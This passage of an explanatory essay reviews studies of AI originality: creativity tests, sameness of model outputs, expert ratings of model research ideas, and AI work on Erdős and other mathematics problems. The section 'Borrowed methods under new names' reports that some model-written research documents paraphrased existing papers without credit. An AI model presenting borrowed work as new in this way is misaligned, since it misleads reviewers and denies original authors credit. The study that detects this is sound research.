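The fraction is the cosine similarity. It is 1 for embeddings that point in the same direction and close to 0 for unrelated ones. If "book" had the embedding (1, 0) and "doorstop" had (0.6, 0.8), their similarity would be 0.6 and their distance 0.4. Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers. A use counts as original if its embedding is far from the object's, and a list of nouns scores well if the nouns' embeddings are far from each other.

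These scores measure novelty but not usefulness, the other half of creativity. "Photosynthesis" is far in meaning from "book", but nobody can use a book for photosynthesis. The scores also don't show where an idea came from. A model trained on thousands of lists of uses for a brick can repeat an unusual use from one of them and get the same score as a person who thought of it.

Wenger and Kenett (2025), in *We're Different, We're the Same*, gave all three tests to 22 models and 102 people. Their statistical comparison used seven models, each from a different developer, including GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Llama 3. The models were slightly more original than people on the alternative uses test (0.711 against 0.696), clearly more original on divergent association (0.801 against 0.753), and less original on forward flow (0.603 against 0.637).

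The result is roughly a draw, and it depends on which people took part. Wenger and Kenett recruited their participants online. They also checked data from earlier studies that other researchers had run in person, and those participants had scored higher on all three tests. The models are also from 2024 or earlier, and developers have since replaced them.

### Drawing a circle with a teapot

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, tested whether models could solve a problem by finding a new use for an object, which listing uses for a book doesn't require. For example, someone has to draw a circle without a compass and can choose a ruler, a teapot with a round bottom or a stove. People associate the ruler with a compass, but only the teapot can be used to draw the circle. In a second version, participants chose the object that went best with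 a compass, and the ruler was the right answer.

| | Chose the associated object when asked what goes together | Chose the useful object when asked to solve the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 3 to 7 | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| text-davinci-003 (an older GPT model) | 59.9% | 8.9% |

The oldest GPT model scored much worse on the problems than the 33% or so expected from guessing, so its errors weren't simply random. The association between the words seems to have led it to choose the wrong object.

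Yiu and colleagues used these results to support their view that a language model is a cultural technology, like writing, print or a library, which passes on what people already know. It can produce new text by generalising within existing knowledge, much as the editors of an encyclopaedia entry together write something that none of them would have written alone. They argue that innovation requires going beyond that knowledge, usually by acting on the world and seeing what happens.

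Their other example was a machine that lights up when someone puts certain blocks on it. Four-year-olds experimented with it and worked out which blocks mattered. Language models received a written description of those experiments and failed to work out the rule. This comparison favours the children, who could choose what to try next. Some models' answers also cited the researchers' published articles as their source, which shows how hard it is to keep a psychological test out of the training text.

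Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado (2025), in *Reasoning about Affordances*, questioned Yiu and colleagues' conclusion about tools. They pointed out that the gap between children and adults (10.5 points) was larger than the gap between GPT-4 and children (9.3 points), yet Yiu and colleagues had not concluded that children struggle to innovate. They wrote 20 new problems so that models could not have seen the answers, and added a second misleading object to each. For example, the options for sweeping a floor without a broom were a wig (the right answer), a bucket, laundry detergent and an irrelevant object.

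When prompted to name an object immediately, GPT-4o scored 12 to 14 percentage points below 100 British adults. When prompted to assess each object separately before choosing, it scored 85%, less than one point below them. A second experiment with 296 people gave similar results, with 86.0% for GPT-4o and 88.2% for people. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 52.3% even with the longer prompt. Its output ruled out a wig because it is a hair accessory and not a cleaning tool, whereas GPT-4o's output described how the hair could work like bristles.

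Both GPT models did very badly on a problem that 80% of people solved, cutting a cucumber into cubes with a ruler. They answered that a ruler isn't sharp enough. Gjerde and colleagues suggest that this may be hard to learn without handling a ruler and a cucumber.

These results undermine the claim that a model trained on text and images can't pass this kind of test, but they are weaker evidence that models innovate. The participants chose from a short list, which is easier than thinking of the wig unprompted. Some solutions may also have been in the training data, even if the questions were new. For example, another correct choice was a beach towel in place of oven mittens, and people already use towels to take hot dishes out of ovens. Nobody searched a training corpus for the 20 solutions.

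Yiu and colleagues also qualified their argument, saying that systems that learn by acting and receiving rewards come closer to seeking the truth, though the ones they tested were still far behind children. Developers now train many language models partly by rewarding correct solutions, so "cultural technology" describes a base model better than it describes a current assistant.

### Better stories that resemble each other

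In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) measured originality and variety in the same experiment. They asked 293 people to write an eight-sentence story for teenagers and young adults. One group worked alone, a second could ask GPT-4 for one three-sentence story idea, and a third could ask for up to five. Another 600 people then rated the stories without knowing that some writers had had help.

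The raters judged novelty by how novel, original and rare a story seemed, and usefulness by whether it suited its audience and could become a published book. Stories from the group with one idea were rated 5.4% higher for novelty and 3.7% higher for usefulness than stories by people working alone. In the group with up to five ideas, the increases were 8.1% and 9.0%. Nearly all the benefit went to writers who had done poorly on the divergent association task. The ideas made little difference to those who had done well, whose stories got high ratings anyway.

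The stories also became more alike. Doshi and Hauser calculated the cosine similarity between each story and the average of the other stories in its group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Access to one idea raised it by 0.87 points, and access to five raised it by 0.72. Each increase was about a tenth of the 8.1-point range of scores among people working alone.

Each writer therefore had a reason to use the ideas, even though doing so made the stories less varied as a group. But all the ideas came from GPT-4. If the sameness came from that model's tendencies, writers could avoid it by using different models.

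### Seven models and 102 people

Wenger and Kenett designed their study to check this. They combined each participant's answers to a prompt, calculated an embedding for the combined text, and measured the cosine distance between every pair of participants' embeddings. A higher average distance means more variety.

| Test | Variety among models | Variety among people |
|---|---|---|
| Alternative uses | 0.459 | 0.738 |
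| Alternative uses, one-word answers only | 0.708 | 0.850 |
| Forward flow | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent association | 0.665 | 0.819 |

The models' answers varied much less than people's in every test, even though individual answers were about as original. Using models from several companies would therefore have restored little of the lost variety, at least among those tested.

Style could explain part of the gap. If all models write four-word phrases that begin with a verb, their answers will look similar even when their ideas differ. Wenger and Kenett reworded the prompt until the models' answers were about as long as people's, which barely changed the result. But when they counted only one-word uses, the gap shrank by about half, from 0.28 to 0.14. They conclude that the similarity is in the substance of the answers. The remaining gap supports this, but the drop suggests that 0.28 overstates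 the difference.

The sample of models is small too. Seven models form only 21 pairs for each prompt, and each model appears in six of them, so the pairs aren't independent and the paper's tiny p-values overstate the certainty. Still, the gap was 1.4 to 2.2 standard deviations in the main comparisons, which is too large to dismiss. The human answers also look genuine. The researchers removed 12 of the 114 people they recruited as possible bots, and the remaining answers were about as varied as those from the earlier studies, which mostly predate chatbots.

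### The "Artificial Hivemind"

Psychological tests are unlike most of what people ask a chatbot. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as for a motto or a product description. They tested more than 70 models on 100 of these requests and reported detailed results for 25.

Each model answered each request 50 times at a temperature of 1. The researchers used top-p sampling with a value of 0.9, so the model chose each token from the smallest set of most likely tokens that covered 90% of the probability. They then calculated the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the answers.

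Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for randomly paired answers from the whole collection. For answers from two different models, the average ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising" to describe a phone case, and two Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a page about success and wealth.

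The researchers called this the Artificial Hivemind and warned that it could make human thought more uniform over time. In their best-known example, they asked for a metaphor about time. A two-dimensional chart of the 1,250 answers showed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They also tried min-p, another sampling method meant to increase variety, at a temperature of 2, but 81% of pairs of answers still had a similarity above 0.7, and 61.2% were above 0.8.

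Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reexamined these claims. They collected 9,000 new metaphors on 12 topics from 15 models made by Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Jiang and colleagues also gave them answers from 43 of the original models.

The two groups in the chart turned out to be misleading. An embedding has hundreds of dimensions, and in the new data the two dimensions that such a chart shows captured only 25% to 41% of the variation. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore had a language model read each of the 750 new answers about time and list what it compared time to. Some answers offered several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%:

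| Image | Share of new answers |
|---|---|
| River | 80.5% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% |
| Pickpocket | 16.4% |
| Weaver | 13.6% |
| Fire | 6.0% |
| Each of the 32 other images | 4.1% or less |

The river appeared in 90.2% of the original models' answers, weaving appeared in only 3.3%, and the many other images were also rare.

This corrects the description, but it doesn't make the models look more varied. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated an effective number of images from each image's share, p:

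effective number = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

The effective number is 2 when two images are equally common and about 1.4 when they split 90% to 10%. It was 6.2 for all the new answers, but many of the less common metaphors came from five models that often offered a list. Among the 617 answers that committed to a single metaphor, the river made up 85.1% and the effective number was 1.9. Two people who each received one of these answers at random would both get the river about 72% of the time. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics, so these figures overstate how alike the answers are in general.

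### Why a similarity score needs a comparison group

If 90% of people complete "as busy as a" with "bee", two people chosen at random will give the same answer at least 81% of the time. A model that matches itself 81% of the time on this phrase is therefore no more repetitive than people are, but the same figure would be alarming for the first line of a novel. A similarity score means little without a measured baseline for the same task.

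Jiang and colleagues compared how similar answers to the same request were with how similar answers to different requests were. Almost any writer's answers would be more alike when the request is the same. Two descriptions of a phone case share a subject, a vocabulary and a rough length, and neither resembles an answer about oxygen in the atmosphere. In one version of the paper, they do say that the random pairs of answers to different requests are only a guide to the similarity scale.

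Schaeffer and colleagues used a stricter comparison, pairing answers that responded to the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor for time. They identified the different ideas by grouping the answers' embeddings or by having a language model label the answers. The typical similarity of these pairs was already 0.70 to 0.72, and between 20% and 32% of them exceeded 0.8, the threshold meant to indicate that models had converged.

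Doshi and Hauser's data also show that text can score high on similarity without copying. Stories by people working alone had an average similarity of 82.85 out of 100 to GPT-4 ideas on the same topic that the writers had never seen, though scores from different embedding programs aren't directly comparable.

A real effect remains after this correction. In the original study, 61.2% of pairs had a similarity above 0.8, about two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. The problem persists in the newer models, whose answers had an average similarity of 0.805 to other answers from the same model.

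Even the stricter comparison can't show that models repeat themselves more than people do. It leaves out every pair with the same idea, and people repeat each other's ideas too. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, and a model that uses it constantly could be reproducing a human habit or exaggerating one. Only human answers to the same requests could show which, and Jiang and colleagues did not collect any. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect some in a small online pilot but didn't use it because they suspected that language models had written most of the answers.

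Wenger and Kenett's study compares models with people, so it is better evidence that models are unusually alike, although its prompts are artificial. Nobody has yet made the same comparison with the requests in *Artificial Hivemind*.

### Asking for something less obvious

Schaeffer and colleagues quote Jiang and colleagues as concluding that developers needed to solve the problem of sameness during training. Another version of Jiang's paper describes training as only part of the solution. The evidence was that min-p sampling had failed, but Schaeffer and colleagues argue that no one had shown that min-p increases variety. They instead tried five new prompts, including one that asked the model to write as a poet known for startling images and another that told it to work out what most models would write and then do something else.

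All five made the embeddings more spread out on most measures. With the strongest prompts, the share of the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35% of the answers that a language model could classify. The effective number of ideas rose only from 3.3 to 4.0, which could be chance. The share of answers that the model couldn't classify rose from 20% to between 39% and 45%. Some of these may have been too original to classify and others may have made no sense, but nobody rated their quality.

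Other studies have also found limits to what prompting can do. When Wenger and Kenett told models to be as bold as possible and promised them $200 for the best score, the variety of their answers on the alternative uses test rose from 0.459 to 0.576, which closed about two-fifths of the gap with people. According to *IDEAFix* (2026), some prompts made individual ideas more novel, but different models' ideas stayed alike and leaned heavily towards digital technology. So a user can get a less predictable answer by asking for one, but users who ask in the same way may still get similar answers.

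### Where the sameness could come from

Wenger suspected from the start that training data helped make the models' outputs similar. She told Duke University that commercial models had all learned from the same internet and had the same goal. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026) also points to shared web collections such as Common Crawl, along with similar designs and similar later training. Jiang and colleagues suggest that some models may have learned from other models' output. None of these studies tested these explanations by changing the training data.

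Wenger and Kenett found that five Llama models, all from Meta, were hardly more alike than models from different companies (0.441 against 0.445). If each company's own data caused most of the sameness, the Llama models should have resembled each other more. The result is consistent with a cause that all the companies share, but the test had almost no power to detect a difference.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, examined which stage of training produces the sameness. They used the 100 requests from *Artificial Hivemind* and two families of open models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of post-training. The answers were already very similar after the first stage, instruction tuning, with an average similarity above 0.7 for most requests. Preference training, which researchers often blame for the sameness, and the stage after it added only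 a little.

To find out whether instruction tuning creates the sameness, Fortier and colleagues trained a base version of Llama 3.1 on about 1,000 examples. These included 30 metaphors that showed the format but used none of the topics or images in the test. The trained model still repeated certain images for four of the five topics. The researchers then added one strange metaphor for each topic, including "Time is a sandwich". The model did not adopt the sandwich image and continued to compare time to a river. However, adding a single example of an image that was already common in its output made that image much more common.

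The paper's conclusion that instruction tuning can amplify an existing preference but can't introduce a new one is too strong, because the model did learn the sandwich when it appeared five to seven times. The experiment also covered only one small model, and instruction datasets for commercial models are far larger.

The clearest evidence comes from base models. When the prompt was simply "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", the answers varied widely and included a rubber band and a worm. When the researchers put "Sure! Happy to help." in front of the same words, the models settled on a few images. The table shows each model's favourite with that opening:

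| Topic | Llama 3.1 | OLMo 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |

These models had therefore learned both variety and sameness in pretraining, and four words determined which one appeared. We would expect this if a model infers who is writing and continues as that writer would. Wenger and Kenett's results also fit this explanation. Of the four system prompts they tried, "You are a helpful assistant" produced the least variety, even less than an instruction to be bland and unoriginal.

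The sameness may not come from human writers. Recent web text includes answers written by chatbots, and a cheerful offer of help in the prompt may lead a base model to imitate them. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 needed less prompting to converge, and suggest that its pretraining data may have contained more text resembling instructions and answers.

Sampling settings can also make outputs more alike. Top-p sampling at 0.9 discards up to a tenth of the probability at each step, always from the least likely tokens. If a model's choice of image depended on one token and the model gave "river" a probability of 72%, this setting could raise that probability to 80% without changing what the model had learned.

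Fortier and colleagues didn't study the pretraining text in detail, but in a preliminary check they found that how often something appears in the corpus doesn't by itself predict how strongly the models converge. If that holds up, people's fondness for rivers can be only part of the explanation, because a model that matched the frequencies in its training text would converge most where human writers do.

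## Originality in research ideas and mathematics

Research allows stricter tests of originality than stories and metaphors do. Other researchers can search the literature for earlier versions of an idea and carry the idea out to see whether it works. In mathematics, a computer can sometimes confirm that a proof is correct.

### Ideas that experts rated as more novel

For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024) recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers. Forty-nine each wrote a research idea, and 79 reviewed ideas without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. To produce the model's ideas, a program looked up related papers, had the model write 4,000 short ideas on each topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament.

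On a scale from 1 to 10, the reviewers gave the model's ideas an average of 5.64 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84. They rated the model's ideas slightly lower for feasibility. Each expert submitted one idea, while the model's ideas were selected from 4,000 per topic, of which only about 200 were distinct.

Si and colleagues acknowledged that even experts find novelty hard to judge, and proposed a follow-up in which researchers would carry out the ideas. They reported the results in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025). They assigned ideas at random to 43 researchers, each of whom spent more than 100 hours on the experiments and wrote a short paper. Other experts then reviewed the papers without knowing where the ideas came from. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) lists how the average scores changed:

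| Score | Model's ideas | Experts' ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty | −1.05 | −0.01 |
| Excitement | −1.76 | +0.08 |
| Effectiveness | −1.88 | −0.05 |
| Overall | −1.98 | −0.63 |

Before the experiments, reviewers expected the model's ideas to be more effective than the experts', scoring them 6.00 on average against 4.83. Once reviewers could see the results, the averages were 4.13 and 4.78, and the model's apparent advantage disappeared. Stricter reviewing can't explain this by itself, because it should have lowered the experts' scores just as much. The experts' lead after the experiments is small enough to be chance, so the study doesn't show that their ideas were better.

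The fall in the novelty score is odd, since running an experiment can't change whether somebody had the idea before. Perhaps a full paper makes it easier to recognise earlier work, or perhaps the first reviewers' novelty scores partly reflected how exciting an idea sounded.

### Borrowed methods under new names

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts to look for existing work that resembled 50 research documents written by language models. The experts found that 12 of the 50 documents (24%) either paraphrased an existing paper or borrowed significantly from one. A document counted as a paraphrase if each step of its method corresponded to a step in the earlier work. The documents didn't credit their sources, and the plagiarism detectors built into the programs that wrote them missed the copying.

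A reviewer could mistake a renamed method for a new one. Suppose a published method is to ask a model the same question ten times and trust the answer only if eight of the ten agree. A proposal calls this "consensus resonance", describes the ten answers as "parallel witnesses" and sets a "resonance threshold" of 80%. The method is identical, but a reviewer who hasn't read the original paper sees an unfamiliar name and no citation, and may well give the proposal a high score for novelty.

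Adding reviewers helps only a little if the source is obscure. If each of three reviewers independently has a 10% chance of knowing the source, the chance that none of them does is 0.9³, or about 73%. Reviewers must also assess much besides novelty, whereas Gupta and Pruthi's experts were looking only for sources.

A high novelty rating from a reviewer is therefore weak evidence that an idea is new. It doesn't follow that 24% of the ideas in the earlier study were plagiarised, because the two studies used different documents. Nor does this show that models borrow more than people do, since experts would have to search equally hard for the sources of human proposals to establish that.

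Automatic reviewing may not help much either. In controlled tests, Gupta and Pruthi found that plagiarism detectors did poorly even on ideas that a model had deliberately copied. *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas* (2026) cites research that found that reviews written by language models concentrate on technical validity and address novelty less than expert reviews do.

### Ten solutions that already existed

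Mathematicians can make the same mistake about novelty, even when every proof is correct. The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, and Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester keeps a list of them on a website. In October 2025, Kevin Weil, an OpenAI manager, announced that GPT-5 had "found solutions" to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems and made progress on another 11.

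Bloom called this "a dramatic misinterpretation", according to The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened*. The website listed a problem as open if Bloom didn't know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found published solutions that he had missed. OpenAI's researchers deleted most of the posts and admitted the mistake.

Finding those papers was useful because mathematicians in different fields may use different terms for the same thing, so a solution can go unnoticed for decades. Terence Tao, a leading mathematician, considered literature search the most immediate use for AI in mathematics. But the announcement made it sound as if GPT-5 had worked out the proofs itself. The Decoder reports that at least one OpenAI researcher knew it hadn't and still wrote that it had "found solutions".

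### Sixty-eight open problems

The research organisation Epoch AI and Bloom later built a test to avoid this kind of mistake. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) began with the 652 problems still open on the website in August 2026. Many Erdős problems are obscure, and some that AI systems had solved needed only a small change to a known technique. Bloom therefore chose problems whose solution would merit a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. The test has 68 conjectures from 65 problems.

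A model must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. A Lean proof spells out every step in a form that a small program, called the kernel, can check. A second program checks that the model has proved exactly the stated conjecture without adding assumptions. The model gets one attempt and a budget of $300 per conjecture. It has no internet access, but it has an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers dated up to 2022.

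In the first run, a pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also resolved a third, but Adamczewski and Bloom excluded it because it cost $405, which was over their spending limit. They had set the limit using a cheaper model's prices because OpenAI hadn't yet published Astra's.

They made further attempts with larger budgets and different settings. In all, Astra resolved five conjectures at a cost of more than $220,000. They tried most of the others two to five times each, without success.

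The conjecture that cost $405 was one of Erdős's first, from 1931. It concerns sets of whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum. The set {1, 2, 4, 8} has this property, and so does {3, 5, 6, 7}, whose largest number is smaller. Erdős conjectured that the largest number in such a set of n numbers is always at least some fixed positive fraction of 2ⁿ. In the best earlier construction, the largest number was about 0.22 × 2ⁿ. Astra's proof shows that for any positive fraction, however small, some set has a largest number below that fraction of 2ⁿ, so the conjecture is false.

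Another of the five is the Erdős–Sós conjecture, from 1962. It concerns graphs, which are networks of points joined by edges, and trees, which are connected networks without loops. If a graph has n points and more than (k − 2)n/2 edges, the conjecture says, it must contain every tree with k points, provided that n is at least k. Astra's proof is short. Take every way of listing the graph's points in order, and count the later points in each list that share an edge with the first. If the graph has m edges, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. Astra proved that if some tree with k points is missing from the graph, the total can't exceed (k − 2)n!. Together these give

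2m(n − 1)! ≤ (k − 2)n!, and therefore m ≤ (k − 2)n/2

So a graph with more edges than that must contain every such tree. Counting the same thing in two ways is one of the oldest methods in this branch of mathematics. The new part was finding something to count that settled the problem.

The evidence suggests that Astra didn't simply recall these proofs. None of the 68 conjectures had a known solution in August 2026. The 2025 episode shows that a published solution can escape notice, but that is less likely here because many mathematicians had worked on most of these problems. Astra solved one problem in all four attempts, and Adamczewski and Bloom think the four proofs contain three distinct arguments. A model reproducing a proof from its training text would more likely have given the same one each time. Two of the five results contradicted what Erdős expected, so Astra can't have got them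 by repeating his opinion.

Adamczewski and Bloom are more cautious about how original the ideas are. Solutions to open problems often combine known techniques, and experts may need a long time to tell a significant new idea from a repackaged one. Bloom considers the hardest of the five to be the proof of a conjecture about how many edges a graph can have without containing a given smaller graph. Bloom doesn't yet know how this proof relates to earlier work.

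By 29 October 2026, people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to the test's web page, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from a single OpenAI release. Among the models Epoch AI had tested, the latest published training cutoff was June 2026, before any of the solutions. Models with later cutoffs may have been trained on the solutions, in which case Epoch AI can leave those problems out of the comparison.

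### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 sets of related results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average computation per result at about three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI claimed to have fully solved 63% of the 372 problems and to have solved special cases of another 27%.

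One manuscript claims to prove the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis, which is a famous unsolved problem about prime numbers. "If a human did this, it would be an instant Fields Medal", the mathematician Alex Kontorovich said in The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release* (2026). But the result didn't come from the standard procedure, and people had edited the manuscript to make it readable, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

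About 42% of the main results came with Lean proofs. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (2026) gives a lower count, 127 solved problems, which would be 34% of the 372. A Lean proof is strong evidence, but only for the statement written in Lean. When Leech and colleagues wrote four days after the release, nobody had confirmed that the Lean statements matched the original problems.

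In September, OpenAI released a paper and a Lean proof presenting a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a $1 million prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge showed that the Lean proof didn't match the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). Hansen thinks the Lean proof still solves the problem. OpenAI said its models might have found two different proofs.

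The October manuscripts without Lean proofs depend on human checking. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three of them because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, some to repair proofs and one to correct an outdated citation. Fakti's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* credits OpenAI's own audit with finding the errors, while Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts.

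Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. In late November, Infobae still put the share of main results with Lean proofs at about 42%. Reading the rest will take years because many of the manuscripts are more than 100 pages long.

It is also hard to work out a success rate from the release. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, so the 372 sets of results correspond to roughly 9% of them, including partial solutions. But OpenAI hasn't published the problems that the model failed to solve, and Sutherland has called on it to do so. Without them, nobody outside OpenAI can tell whether the solved problems were easier or closer to published work than the unsolved ones.

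Disputes about checking continued after the release. On 26 October, OpenAI announced three more results. It published the model's output for two of them, a proof of the Kakeya conjecture in geometry and a disproof of a widely held assumption about how fast algorithms can be. It is withholding the third, a 1,147-page proof about the mathematical foundations of particle physics, while five physicists decide what to do with it.

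### Old tricks in new places

One of the clearest signs of where the October results came from is that a mathematician recognised his own work in them. Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026) collected short comments from mathematicians in the days after the release. Roman Sauer wrote that he had often used a trick of replacing a geometric space with an object from another branch of mathematics. He had used it in a paper with Sabine Braun, and Hannah Alpert had extended that work in another paper. The trick and both papers turned up in two of OpenAI's solutions, to problems that Sauer thought "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions "deeply creative".

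Combinations of old ideas can be original by the usual definition, since they can be both new and effective. The model seems to have taken a method from human papers and applied it where its inventor hadn't. Smaller models seem to learn procedures in a similar way, from pretraining documents that work through similar calculations. Quanta Magazine describes a similar case, in which an AI solution to an Erdős problem used a branch of mathematics that no one had successfully applied to that problem. Within days, related techniques had solved other important problems.

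Citations show a contribution like Sauer's, but not everything a model learned from. After OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes solution, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. Infobae reports that OpenAI denied it. Outsiders can't settle such a dispute by searching the training corpus, because the company keeps it private.

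### What reinforcement learning adds

Pretraining may supply the methods, but today's models also go through reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct solutions. Researchers disagree about whether this training teaches a model anything new. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues argued that it mostly makes a model more likely to sample solutions the base model could already produce.

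Their evidence came from a measure called pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of solving it at least once is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Suppose a base model has a 1% chance of solving each of two problems. Reinforcement learning raises its chance on the first problem to 60% and lowers its chance on the second to zero.

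| | 1 attempt | 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1% | 92% |
| After reinforcement learning | 30% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found that trained models did better than base models in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning when given one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them when both had many attempts. They concluded that the training had narrowed the range of problems the models could solve, but that training on a stronger model's worked solutions could add new ways of reasoning.

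One objection is that a base model can reach the right number by bad reasoning if it tries often enough. This is a bigger problem for short numerical answers than for programs, which have to pass tests. It is also unclear what "could already produce" means, because a language model gives every possible sequence of tokens some probability. In principle, even an untrained network could produce a correct proof. If a solution would turn up once in a billion attempts, training that makes it common has added something useful, even if the base model could already produce it in this sense.

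The main experimental reply, *ProRL* (2025), tested longer training. Mingjie Liu and colleagues at Nvidia trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for more than 2,000 steps on a mix of mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles and instructions. On some tasks, the trained model solved problems that the base model never solved, however many attempts it made. The gains were largest where the base model had been weakest. On some mathematics tests where the base model was already strong, the range of problems the model could solve stayed the same or shrank after training, as Yue and colleagues had found.

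The two studies therefore conflict less than their titles suggest. Short training on familiar kinds of problem seems mainly to make a model more likely to produce solutions it already found occasionally, while longer training on less familiar tasks can enable it to solve problems it previously couldn't in any realistic number of attempts. Neither study shows which of these happened in Astra or the unreleased OpenAI model. Both used much smaller models from 2025, and OpenAI hasn't released the base models needed for a comparison.

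### Searching with a checker

An unreliable model can still discover something if a program can recognise a correct answer. Suppose one in 10,000 of a model's candidate proofs is valid. A proof picked at random would almost certainly be invalid, but a checker that accepts only valid proofs would find one after about 10,000 attempts on average.

Lowering the temperature can make a model outperform its sources by favouring their most common answer. A checker, by contrast, can keep an answer that appeared only once. It also removes mistakes that many people share, since a proof containing one will fail however often the mistake occurs in textbooks.

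Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, uses this approach to write programs. A person supplies a starting program and a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats a cycle:

1. It selects some of the best programs found so far and puts them in a prompt.
2. A language model suggests changes to the code.
3. The scoring program runs each new version and measures how well it does.
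4. The best versions go into a store from which AlphaEvolve draws later prompts.

After a few rounds, the language model is working from programs that no training document contains. Each change may be ordinary programming, but the improvements accumulate because the scoring program selects which changes to keep. AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, compared with 49 when a method from 1969 is applied twice. DeepMind also tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 open problems in mathematics. It matched the best known result in about three-quarters and improved on it in about a fifth.

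AlphaEvolve needs something it can score, such as an algorithm or an arrangement of points, but most open problems require a proof of a general statement. Lean allows the same kind of search on these problems because a program can check the proof. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an agent that Tsoukalas and colleagues ran on 353 statements of Erdős problems written in Lean. The agent resolved nine statements from seven problems, but only four of those problems were unambiguously settled. Some of the other statements were variants or parts of a problem, so a valid proof still left the main question open.

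Formalising a proof can also take much more work than discovering it. When an OpenAI model disproved an Erdős conjecture about distances between points in May 2026, the written proof took 18 pages. A later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because Lean's library lacked a result that the written proof could cite (Epoch AI, *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*, 2026). A model can therefore have the right idea and still fail the test because the money runs out during formalisation.

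A checker also doesn't choose what is worth proving. Adamczewski and Bloom quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who finds that discovering the statements of crucial intermediate results is often much harder than proving them. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, Erdős and the mathematicians he read had already supplied the questions. OpenAI's manuscripts may be different, because some of their questions were so specific, or so contrary to what experts believed, that several mathematicians doubted anyone at OpenAI had thought of them and suggested that the model had. According to Infobae, OpenAI did not respond when *Scientific American* asked.

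## Filtering the pretraining text

Developers discard most of the web text they collect before training a model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) applied the filters behind DCLM-Baseline, a widely used public dataset, to a sample of web pages, and only about 2% of the text was left. A model can't copy a myth from a discarded page or combine an idea on that page with another, so the choice of filter could change both how many human mistakes the model repeats and how inventive it is. But developers mostly judge filters by the resulting models' benchmark scores, which are a poor measure of either.

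### From web pages to training documents

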